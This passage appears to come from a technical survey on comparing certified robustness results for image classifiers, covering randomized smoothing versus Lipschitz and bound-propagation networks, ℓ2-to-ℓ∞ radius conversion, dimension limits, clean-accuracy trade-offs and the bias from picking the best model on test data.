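Chen and colleagues (2024) tested ImageNet at 64 × 64 in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*. To make the comparisons within their paper fair, they retrained several earlier smoothing methods at that size and shrank the input images to 64 × 64 for the denoiser methods. Their results do not belong in the same table as results at 224 × 224, because a radius of 0.5 at the smaller size corresponds to 1.75 at the larger one.

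### Bounds from unmatched grids

When two papers use the same pixel scale and resolution but different grids of radii, a reader can still bound a classifier's certified accuracy at a radius its paper doesn't report. Certified accuracy never rises with r, so its value at any radius is at most the value reported at a smaller radius and at least the value reported at a larger one.

The table applies this to Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 and the LipNeXt network with 85.0% clean accuracy. Single numbers are published certified accuracies in per cent, and ranges are bounds.

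| Radius | Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | 61 to 77 | 73.2 |
| 0.25 | 61 | 58.8 to 73.2 |
| 0.282 | 42 to 61 | 58.8 |
| 0.424 | 42 to 61 | 43.3 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 0 to 43.3 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 0 to 43.3 |

In every row, the published number for one classifier falls inside the range for the other, so the two papers' tables do not show which classifier has the higher certified accuracy at any of these radii. The crossing near 0.28 is only a straight-line estimate.

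Bounds are sometimes enough to show which method is ahead. The best network that Hu, Leino and colleagues trained, CHORD LiResNet, has a certified accuracy of 66.6% at radius 0.282. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers, trained at four noise levels, reach at most 61% at 0.25. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so they also reach at most 61% at 0.282. The Lipschitz network is therefore ahead by at least 5 points, though it is four years newer and its training set included generated images.

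The bounds hold only within one classifier, so a reader first has to check that the numbers come from the same one. For example, the two LipNeXt networks for ImageNet have different certified-accuracy curves. At 36/255, the network trained for radius 1 has a certified accuracy between 22.4% and its clean accuracy of 41.0%, so it is below the other network's 41.2%.

### Straight lines between grid points

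Linear interpolation between two published points gives a single estimate instead of a range, and the estimate is often close. CHORD LiResNet allows a check because Hu, Leino and colleagues also reported a result at a radius of 0.25, apparently for the same network, since the clean accuracy is also 87.0%. Its certified accuracy is 78.1% at 0.141 and 66.6% at 0.282. Interpolation gives 69.2% at 0.25, and the published value is 69.5%.

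Linear interpolation works badly for Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.12, which has a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.25 and zero at 0.5. At 0.48, interpolation gives 5%, but the true figure is zero because the classifier can't certify any radius above 0.46. At 0.45, interpolation gives 12%, but the true figure would be around 40% if accuracy kept falling at the rate it does between 0 and 0.25.

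A curve without a cap can also be far from the interpolated line. The certified accuracy of the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 falls from 61% at radius 0.25 to 42% at 0.5, so about 1,900 of the 10,000 test images have certified radii in that interval. The line is accurate throughout the interval only if these radii are evenly spread. Certified accuracy could already be 42% at 0.26 if they were all just above 0.25, or still 61% at 0.49 if they were all just below 0.5. An interpolated value is therefore an uncertified estimate, and only the value at the next larger grid point is guaranteed.

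Researchers could avoid the problem by publishing the certified radius of every test image, which smoothing and the Lipschitz margin formula compute anyway. Anyone could then count the images certified at whatever radius another paper used.

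## Comparing certificates across norms

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, whereas most researchers who work on bound propagation train and test their networks on ℓ∞ balls. Comparing the two requires converting one kind of radius into the other, which can shrink the radius by a factor of up to 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet.

Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the smoothing certificate depends only on a perturbation's Euclidean length. An ℓ∞ ball is a box in which each pixel value varies within its own interval, and bound propagation starts from such intervals. To certify an ℓ2 ball of radius R, plain interval propagation would have to start from a box that extends R in every coordinate. The corners of that box are R√d from the input, where d is the number of input values. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del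 Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the restriction to ℓ∞ as standard in certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can certify it.

### Fitting one ball inside another

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is at least its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and at most √d times its ℓ∞ norm, where d is the number of input values. The two norms are equal when only one value changes, and the ℓ2 norm is √d times the ℓ∞ norm when all values change by the same amount. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of up to R/√d. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε covers every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to ε, and no larger ℓ2 ball fits inside the certified ℓ∞ ball.

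The table applies both conversions to common ℓ∞ radii. The last column gives the lowest noise level σ at which smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001 can certify the required ℓ2 radius, since the certified radius is capped at 3.81σ.

| Dataset | d | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed to cover it | ℓ2 radius it guarantees | Lowest σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.435 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
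| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.031 | 0.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 0.435 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

The smoothed cat image has an ℓ2 radius of 0.316, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5/255. The Lipschitz network's radius of 0.24 converts to 1.1/255. Neither image would count as certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. In the other direction, a network certified at 8/255 in ℓ∞ has a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 0.031, less than a quarter of the smallest radius in Lipschitz papers.

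Both conversions give valid lower bounds, but the true radius can be much larger. For example, if three linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 each have a decision boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.435 from an image, conversion gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 for all three.

- If the classifier weights all pixel values equally, its true ℓ∞ radius is also 2/255.
- If its weights are random draws from a normal distribution, the true radius is about 2.5/255.
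- If it uses only one pixel value, the true radius is 0.435, or 111/255.

For Gaussian smoothing, a certifier that uses only p_A cannot convert an ℓ2 radius R into an ℓ∞ radius larger than R/√d. The worst-case base classifier has a flat boundary, which may be perpendicular to the direction in which all pixel values change equally. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size R/√d can then move the input the full distance R towards that boundary.

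### The comparison at 2/255

The best-known use of this conversion comes from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Salman and colleagues took the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with the highest certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 and compared it with earlier results at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The figures are percentages:

| Method | Kind of certificate | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Clean accuracy |
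|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | Smoothing | 68.2 | 86.2 |
| Carmon and colleagues | Smoothing | 63.8 ± 0.5 | 80.7 ± 0.3 |
| Wong and Kolter, ensemble | Deterministic | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Wong and Kolter, single network | Deterministic | 53.9 | 68.3 |
| Interval bound propagation | Deterministic | 50.0 | 70.2 |

The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 4.6 points higher than that of the best deterministic method, even though the comparison used a norm that does not suit smoothing. Its clean accuracy was 22 points higher.

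Part of this lead probably comes from extra training data. Salman and colleagues chose the best of all the models in their paper, including some pretrained on downsampled ImageNet and some trained with 500,000 additional unlabeled images. They do not say which model they chose. Without extra data, their best certified accuracies were 73% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, and linear interpolation gives 62% at 0.435. With both kinds of extra data, the accuracies were 81% and 63%, which gives 68% at 0.435 and matches the published 68.2%. Carmon and colleagues also used the unlabeled images, while the deterministic networks were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

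Deterministic methods have since improved. Melis and colleagues introduced AD-CERT, which trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher while keeping its interval bounds tight. With α,β-CROWN as the verifier, it reaches 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 79.2% clean accuracy. Plain interval training also improved, from 50.0% in the 2019 table to 56.0% in a later, better-tuned benchmark that they cite.

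The smoothed classifier from 2019 is thus still 3 points ahead of AD-CERT, but the extra data probably adds more than that. If the estimate of 62% is right, AD-CERT would beat smoothing without extra data by about 3 points. The monotonic bounds can't confirm this, because they put smoothing without extra data anywhere from 58% to 73%.

Conversion also handicaps deterministic ℓ2 methods. Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network has a certified accuracy of 43.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.424. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 by conversion requires a slightly larger ℓ2 radius, 0.435, so the network's converted accuracy is at most 43.3%, at least 21 points below AD-CERT. Smoothing would therefore appear to win by a very large margin at 2/255 if this network were the only deterministic entry in a table, but only narrowly if the table included AD-CERT.

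On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues reported 38.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and 54.6% clean accuracy, compared with 28.6% and 57.2% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier. Both classifiers are smoothed, so these results do not compare smoothing with deterministic methods. Salman and colleagues rounded the required ℓ2 radius from 1.52 down to 1.5, which strictly certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.986/255. The rounding probably adds less than a percentage point to the certified accuracy.

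### The order at 8/255

To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With extra data, Salman and colleagues' best classifiers certify 30% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.5 and 25% at 1.75, so they probably certify close to 25% at 1.74. The table compares this with the deterministic results that Melis and colleagues list. In the SortNet network, no class score can change by more than the largest change to any input value, so its Lipschitz margin certificate applies directly to ℓ∞.

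| ℓ∞ radius | Smoothing (2019) | AD-CERT (2026) | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| 8/255 | 25 to 30 | 35.8 | 40.4 |

Smoothing leads both deterministic methods at the smaller radius and trails both at the larger one. Linear interpolation between the two radii suggests that it falls behind AD-CERT at about 3.5/255. SortNet's lead at 8/255 is well known. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which develops a training method for ordinary ReLU networks, omits this setting from one comparison because Lipschitz-based methods clearly lead there.

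The smoothing results are seven years older than AD-CERT, so a newer smoothed classifier could do better at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. But age alone does not explain the gap, since interval training dates from 2018 and reaches 35.3% at 8/255 in the tuned benchmark.

The ranking of the methods changes with ε because they lose accuracy for different reasons. At a very small radius, certified accuracy is close to clean accuracy, and smoothing has an advantage because it works with any base classifier. A network that a verifier can certify needs special training, which lowers its clean accuracy. The teacher network that Melis and colleagues used at 2/255 had 88.7% clean accuracy and withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72.4% of images, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second time limit. The network trained to imitate the teacher has a clean accuracy 9.5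 points lower.

As ε grows, the noise level that smoothing needs becomes the larger problem. A radius of 8/255 requires a σ of at least 0.46, even when all 100,000 noisy copies of an image are classified the same way. For an image with p_A = 0.9, it requires a σ of 1.36, which is more than the whole range of pixel values. One of Salman and colleagues' classifiers certifies 24% of images at r = 1.75 but only 47% at r = 0. AD-CERT and SortNet also lead in clean accuracy at ε = 8/255, with 53.7% and 54.8%.

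### Why other kinds of noise do not help much

In 2020, three groups of researchers proved that changing the shape of the noise can improve ℓ∞ certificates only slightly when the certificates use nothing except class probabilities under noise.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2020) studies noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. The proof uses a base classifier that compares the sum of all d pixel values with a threshold. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by εd. The noise in the individual values partly cancels, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The shift is therefore ε√d/σ standard deviations, so an attacker needs a smaller ε when d is larger.

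If p_A is at least ½ and p_B is the runner-up's probability, the resulting limit on the ℓ∞ radius is

σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 2.6/255, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 1.5/255. So no other independent noise with the same standard deviation can certify more than 1.75 times the Gaussian radius for such an image. At p_A = 0.999, the limit loosens to 7.2 times the Gaussian radius. Kumar and colleagues proved a second limit for a narrower family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, and at p_A = 0.999 it is 3.4 times the Gaussian radius.

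Uniform noise does far worse than these limits. If each value's noise is uniform between −b and b, the ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d, however large p_A is. With σ = 0.25, this bound is 0.07/255. The radius is this small even though uniform noise and ℓ∞ perturbations both fill a box, because when d is large, shifting the noise box slightly along its diagonal moves it out of much of its original volume.

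In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved a lower bound on the noise that randomized smoothing needs. If a noise distribution guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier, the typical size of its noise must grow at least in proportion to ε√d for 99% of an image's d pixel values. They concluded that the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information in high-dimensional images.

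The broadest result is by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. It covers every noise distribution, including one that changes from input to input, and assumes two classes. The smoothing scheme has to meet two conditions:

1. If a class has a probability of at least ½ + s at an input, it keeps a probability of at least ½ at every point within distance ε.
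2. For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier returns a class with probabilities that differ by at least ℓ between the two.

The first condition is robustness, and the second prevents the noise from making all inputs look alike. If s is small enough relative to ℓ, the ℓ∞ radius ε can be at most a constant times 1/√d. Gaussian smoothing reaches this rate, so other noise can improve only the constant. The theorem does not give the constant's value, so it sets no numerical limit for CIFAR-10.

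The second condition is demanding in ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two images that differ in a single pixel value, black in one and white in the other, are at ℓ∞ distance 1. Noise that hides this difference can still leave real photographs distinguishable, because they differ in many pixels.

When a photograph's width and height double, √d doubles, and so does the ℓ2 radius R that block averaging allows, so the ℓ∞ radius, R/√d, stays the same. The dimension results are therefore compatible with Cohen and colleagues' argument that larger images allow more noise, although *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* presents them as an answer to it. The results rule out large ℓ∞ radii for schemes that preserve single-pixel differences, and a classifier of enlarged photographs does not need to preserve those differences.

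A related limit for ℓ2, which is easy to misread in a similar way, is about 5σ for Gaussian noise on images of any size. It comes from a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues that bounds the ℓ2 radius by 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a share of the noise just above p_A. Nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, so √d cancels. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) presents the theorem as evidence that the ℓ2 radius shrinks as d grows, but the theorem doesn't imply this for Gaussian noise.

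### What a fair ℓ∞ contest can measure

The dimension results are evidence against one possible objection to the comparison at 8/255, that Gaussian noise was a poor choice for smoothing. Yang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise of several shapes, and those trained with spherical noise, such as the Gaussian, had the highest certified accuracy in ℓ∞. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes converted Gaussian certificates as the state of the art for smoothing in ℓ∞.

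The limits apply to what vote counts can prove, not to the smoothed classifier's actual robustness. They don't apply to a deterministic verifier, which analyzes the network's weights and can come close to the true robust accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT's network has a certified accuracy of 35.8% and an accuracy under attack of 36.7%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one point. The smoothed classifier's 25% is only a lower bound, so the comparison at 8/255 shows which method can prove more but not which classifier is more robust.

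A smoothing certificate can overcome the limits by using more information about the base classifier. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that computes many additional statistics but is about 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points to double sampling, which collects votes under a second noise distribution and also requires more computation.

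In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) use the gradient of the smoothed probability, which a certifier can estimate from the same kind of noisy votes. They prove that a Gaussian-smoothed probability is determined everywhere by its value and all its derivatives at one point. A certifier that knew all of these perfectly could find the exact region in which the top class keeps more than half of the votes, so the dimension limits cannot hold in general for certificates that use derivatives.

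In practice, Mohapatra and colleagues use only the first derivative. Using it greatly increased certified accuracy in ℓ1 and improved it somewhat in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Sampling error probably limits the ℓ∞ gain. The ℓ∞ radius depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for a fixed number of copies, the error margin on this sum grows in proportion to d.

### Alternatives to conversion

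Alternatively, a paper can report several norms side by side for the same classifier. For standard Gaussian smoothing, the extra columns add no information, because a certified ℓ2 radius of R gives a radius of R in ℓ1 and R/√d in ℓ∞, so the three curves differ only in the scale of the radius axis. The columns are more useful for certifiers that compute a separate bound in each norm, such as a verifier or Mohapatra and colleagues' gradient method. Reporting several norms favors methods with reasonable guarantees in all of them over methods that specialize in one.

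A table comparing certificates across norms works only if all the columns in each row describe the same classifier. Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise is much better than Gaussian or Laplace noise for ℓ1. At an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, their classifiers with uniform noise had a certified accuracy of 59%, compared with 39% for Laplace noise. Yet uniform noise can certify almost nothing in ℓ∞. A table that takes the best smoothed classifier for each norm would make smoothing look strong in every norm, although no single classifier has all those guarantees.

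Researchers can also compare the volumes of the certified regions. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, use volume to compare certificates whose regions are ellipsoids, which can extend farther in directions in which the classifier is more stable. Volume also gives a way to match a ball with a box. For large d, an ℓ2 ball has the same volume as an ℓ∞ box of radius ε when

R ≈ √(2/(πe)) · ε√d ≈ 0.48 ε√d.

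This is about half the radius needed to contain the box. On CIFAR-10, the matching ℓ2 radius is 0.21 for 2/255 and 0.84 for 8/255. The choice between containing the box and matching its volume changes the result at 8/255:

| Rule for matching 8/255 | ℓ2 radius | Smoothing, no extra data | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball contains the box | 1.74 | 24 to 29 | 35.8 | 40.4 |
| Ball has the same volume | 0.84 | 38 to 48 | 35.8 | 40.4 |

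With volumes matched, smoothing beats AD-CERT, and its range includes SortNet's result. But volume is a poor measure of protection against an attacker, because the two certificates cover almost entirely different perturbations. A random point in the box of radius 2/255 has a Euclidean length of about 0.25, and the ball of equal volume has a radius of 0.21, so practically the whole box lies outside the ball. Because their volumes are equal, practically the whole ball also lies outside the box.

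Volumes in high dimensions are also hard to average. On CIFAR-10, a 1% increase in radius multiplies the volume by about 19 trillion, so the few images with the largest regions would determine the mean. Taking the dth root of each volume first avoids this, because the root scales in proportion to the radius.

Mohapatra and colleagues' certificates show another problem that the root cannot solve. For a given p_A, as the gradient approaches its largest possible size, the certified region approaches a half-space, which has infinite volume. This happens when the smoothed classifier behaves like a linear one. The volume score then becomes infinite, even though the ℓ2 distance an attacker must move to reach the boundary is still the ordinary radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

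The remaining option is to compare methods only in the norm they were trained for. This means comparing smoothed classifiers with Lipschitz networks in ℓ2, where neither loses anything through conversion, and comparing ℓ∞ networks such as AD-CERT and SortNet with one another. This rule favors methods that do well in only one norm, because it ignores how badly their certificates perform in others. It also cannot help a user choose between a smoothed classifier and an ℓ∞ network. If the user expects attacks that change every pixel by up to 8/255, the converted results matter, even though they put smoothing at a disadvantage.

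## Clean accuracy and the choice of model at each radius

Two certified accuracies at the same radius and in the same norm can come from classifiers with very different clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. Both smoothing and deterministic methods have training settings that increase certified radii but lower clean accuracy. If researchers report the best model at each radius separately, a reader may wrongly conclude that a single model has both the high clean accuracy and the large certified radii.

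### Trading clean accuracy for radius

The main setting in smoothing is the noise level σ. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) grows in proportion to σ if p_A stays the same, but more noise makes an image harder to recognize, which lowers p_A. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the cat image has a radius of 0.32 before sampling error. Doubling σ to 0.5 increases the radius only if p_A stays above 0.74. The radius rises to 0.42 if p_A falls to 0.80, but shrinks to 0.26 if p_A falls to 0.70.

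Cohen and colleagues found that changing σ after training lowers certified accuracy. They certified at σ = 0.5 using base classifiers trained at several other noise levels, and all of these did worse than the one trained at σ = 0.5. Training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. Their main tables therefore use a separate base classifier for each noise level.

SmoothAdv, the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues, adds a second setting, the largest perturbation ε used in training. In one series of their CIFAR-10 models with σ = 0.25, raising ε from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered certified accuracy at r = 0 from 77% to 64% and raised it at r = 0.75 from 39% to 45%. Raising ε to 2.0 lowered both accuracies, to 53% and 42%.

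In a Lipschitz network, the scale of the scores has a similar effect. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 10, so a finished network's certified radii stay the same. But during training, the scale changes which images most influence the network. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, converts scores into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the right class. With two classes and a margin of 0.34, the right class has a probability of 0.58 and the loss is 0.54. With the scores multiplied by 10, the probability is 0.97 and the loss is 0.03. At the larger scale, widening this margin further would barely reduce the loss, so training mainly corrects misclassified images instead. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, traced the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy by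 scaling the network's Lipschitz bound in this way.

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, control the margin directly through an offset in the loss function. A small offset gave their AOL network high clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at large radii, and a large offset did the reverse.

Training networks for a larger ℓ∞ radius also lowers their clean accuracy. For the AD-CERT networks of Melis and colleagues, it falls from 79.2% at a training radius of 2/255 to 53.7% at 8/255.

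### Certified accuracy without clean accuracy

A classifier that returns "cat" for every image is perfectly robust. It labels 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius, or, if it is a smoothed classifier, at every radius up to the maximum that the sample count allows. A few of Salman and colleagues' training runs seem to have failed in this way. One model with σ = 1.00 has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius they list, from 0 to 2.25. In the same table, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 1.00 has a certified accuracy of 47% at r = 0 and 8% at r = 2.25. A ranking based only on r = 2.25 would put the failed model above it.

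Two useful models can have the same certified accuracy at one radius but different clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report 22% certified accuracy at r = 1.0 for both σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, but clean accuracy is 66% for σ = 0.50 and 47% for σ = 1.00. The σ = 0.50 model is therefore the better choice for anyone who cares only about radii up to 1.0.

Salman and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 38% at r = 1.0 for a model with a clean accuracy of 57%. Their appendix pairs Cohen and colleagues' 22% with a clean accuracy of 47%, which makes SmoothAdv look better on both measures. If the 22% is instead paired with the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' σ = 0.50 model, SmoothAdv gains 16 points of certified accuracy but loses 9 points of clean accuracy.

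### The upper envelope

An upper envelope gives the highest certified accuracy among several models at each radius. The table shows the envelope, in per cent, for Cohen and colleagues' four CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Classifier | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| σ = 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 |
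| Upper envelope | 83 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |

No single classifier matches the envelope at every radius. The σ = 0.25 classifier is within 1 point of it at radii 0.25 and 0.5, but 6 points below it at radius 0 and 22 points below at radius 1.0. The σ = 0.50 classifier matches it from radius 0.5 onward, but is 17 points below at radius 0.

The bottom row combines smoothing results from different classifiers. The 83% clean accuracy comes from the classifier with σ = 0.12, which certifies nothing at r = 0.5. The 43% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 comes from the one with σ = 0.50, whose clean accuracy is 66%. The single classifier that comes closest to both figures has σ = 0.25, with 77% clean accuracy and 42% certified accuracy at r = 0.5.

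Running several smoothed classifiers side by side does not recover the envelope either. Suppose a system returns the label with the largest certified radius. On some image, the classifier with σ = 1.00 certifies "cat" at radius 0.80, and the classifier with σ = 0.12 certifies "dog" at radius 0.30. With exact probabilities, moving the image a distance d changes each radius by at most d. At a distance of 0.25, both radii could be 0.55, and beyond that the system may switch to "dog". The system's certified radius is therefore only 0.25. Even if both classifiers return "cat", this argument guarantees only 0.55, because the second classifier could switch to "dog" at a distance of 0.30, and by 0.55 its radius for "dog" could equal the first classifier's remaining radius for "cat".

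The envelope describes the certified accuracy a user can get by fixing the radius in advance and choosing the best classifier for it. It can also serve as a demanding baseline, because a single model whose curve lies above a rival method's envelope beats every model used to build that envelope. In Cohen and colleagues' plot, a single smoothed 110-layer network has higher certified accuracy at every radius than all three deterministic networks from Wong and colleagues. With a base classifier as small as those networks, smoothing has higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii.

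### Three plots of the same experiments

Salman and colleagues plotted their CIFAR-10 results in three ways, which differ in how much selection they involve:

- The first plot is an envelope over all their experiments. They varied σ, ε, the type of attack used in training, the number of attack steps, and the number of noisy copies per training image. Their appendix lists well over 200 models.
- The second plot has a separate envelope for each σ.
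- The third plot has one curve for each σ, from a single representative model.

An envelope for one σ can still combine results from different models. At σ = 0.25, one model has certified accuracy of 82% at r = 0 and 37% at r = 0.75, while another has 72% and 48% at the same radii. The envelope is therefore at least 82% at r = 0 and at least 48% at r = 0.75, although neither model achieves both. Only the third plot shows curves that a user could obtain from one classifier.

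The summary table in the main text gives the highest certified accuracy at each radius across all experiments, while the clean accuracies are in the appendix. The model that reaches 73% certified accuracy at r = 0.25 has a clean accuracy of 85%. Clean accuracy is 75% for the model that reaches 48% at r = 0.75, 53% for the one that reaches 33% at r = 1.25, and 44% for the one that reaches 16% at r = 2.25. Because these clean accuracies all differ, one row of the summary table combines results from at least four models.

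The first plot also shows a valid use of envelopes. Salman and colleagues attacked Cohen and colleagues' four classifiers and took the highest accuracy under attack at each radius. Their own certified envelope lies above this curve. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so at each radius Salman and colleagues have a model that is more robust on the test images than any of the four earlier classifiers, no matter how tightly those are certified.

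### Choosing the best of many models on test data

Building an envelope from test results favors models that happen to do well on those images. The chosen models' certificates remain valid, but their certified accuracy will tend to be lower on new images. The gap grows with the number of models compared and shrinks with the number of test images.

The optimism can be estimated for k equally good models if any two of them disagree on a share d of the m test images, meaning that one certifies the image correctly and the other does not. Random variation that shifts all the scores equally does not affect which model is chosen. The remaining variation in each model's score has a standard deviation of about √(d/(2m)). If d is 10%, that is 1.0 percentage point on 500 images and 0.22 points on 10,000. If this variation is normally distributed, the best score is on average 1.95 standard deviations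 above the mean for k = 24 and 2.75 for k = 200.

Salman and colleagues trained 24 ImageNet models and tested them on 500 images, so picking the best model at each radius could have added about 2 points to their certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10, with more than 200 models and 10,000 images, it could have added about 0.6. These estimates are probably too high, because most of the models were not close to the best at any given radius. Cohen and colleagues chose among only three ImageNet models, which would add about 0.9 points by the same formula. Comparing a best of 24 with a best of three would therefore inflate SmoothAdv's lead by about 1 point. That is too little to explain its 7-point lead at r = 0.5 (56% against 49%), though it could easily explain a lead of 1 point.

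For smoothed classifiers, selection also weakens the statistical guarantee slightly. The lower bound from Theorem 6 fails with probability ρ for a single model, so a researcher who picks from 200 models should divide ρ by 200. On 10,000 images with α = ρ = 0.001, this raises the correction from 0.24 to 0.30 percentage points.

Small errors can also change which model represents a method. Salman and colleagues' appendix lists results for Cohen and colleagues' four classifiers that differ from the originals by up to 2 points. At r = 0.5, the appendix gives a certified accuracy of 43% for σ = 0.25 and 41% for σ = 0.50, whereas the original figures were 42% and 43%. The best certified accuracy is 43% in both tables, but the corresponding clean accuracy is 75% in the appendix and 66% in the original.

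A researcher can avoid selecting a model on test data by choosing the settings on held-out training images and certifying only the chosen model on the test set. Melis and colleagues define certified accuracy as a share of the "validation set". Whatever the set is called, that share is unbiased only if nobody used the same images to choose settings.

### Separately tuned deterministic models

Deterministic tables can contain envelopes too. AD-CERT's results at 2/255 and 8/255 come from two different networks. LipNeXt's ImageNet results at 36/255 and 1 also come from two networks, because Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Listing the clean accuracy of LipNeXt's 36/255 network next to the certified accuracy of its radius-1 network would overstate the second network's clean accuracy by 16 points.

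On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report results at all radii for each network, so the trade-off is visible. They compare ten networks trained without generated images, and the table shows four of them. SLL is another Lipschitz design. The numbers in brackets are parameter counts.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (136 million) | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
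| SLL (236 million) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LipNeXt (64 million) | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (256 million) | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, 5.7 points above the larger LipNeXt. But its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower, and its certified accuracy is also lower at the two smaller radii. Hu and colleagues note this tradeoff and describe the drop in accuracy as large. By linear interpolation, the two models' certified accuracy curves cross at about 83/255.

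AOL's lead at 108/255 may come mainly from its loss function rather than from layers better suited to large radii. Prach and Lampert's experiments show that a larger offset in the loss produces this pattern. A fair test would train LipNeXt with wider margins until its clean accuracy fell to 71.6%, and then compare the two models at 108/255.

The larger LipNeXt model has 3.5 points more clean accuracy than the smaller one, but 2.6 points less certified accuracy at 108/255. Taking the better of the two at each radius would give 85.0%, 73.2%, 59.2% and 45.9%, but neither network achieves all four.

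### Which clean accuracy

A deterministic network has one clean accuracy, but a smoothing system has at least three accuracies that a paper could call "clean":

- the accuracy of an ordinary network, trained and tested without noise
- the accuracy of the base classifier on single noisy copies of the test images
- the accuracy of the smoothed classifier's majority vote, which also depends on how researchers count abstentions

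An ordinary network's clean accuracy is a poor indicator of the smoothed classifier's accuracy. Cohen and colleagues point out that, at moderately high σ, noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones, so a network trained only on clean images may not recognize noisy ones. Reporting that network's clean accuracy alongside a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy combines results from different classifiers, as does an envelope that takes the best model at each radius.

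The majority vote and the base classifier have different accuracies on the ten invented images from the discussion of abstentions. The majority vote is right on eight of them, or 80%. The base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies is the average share of votes that go to the right class. If that share is 30% on one of the images the vote gets wrong and 20% on the other, the average over all ten is 68.5%.

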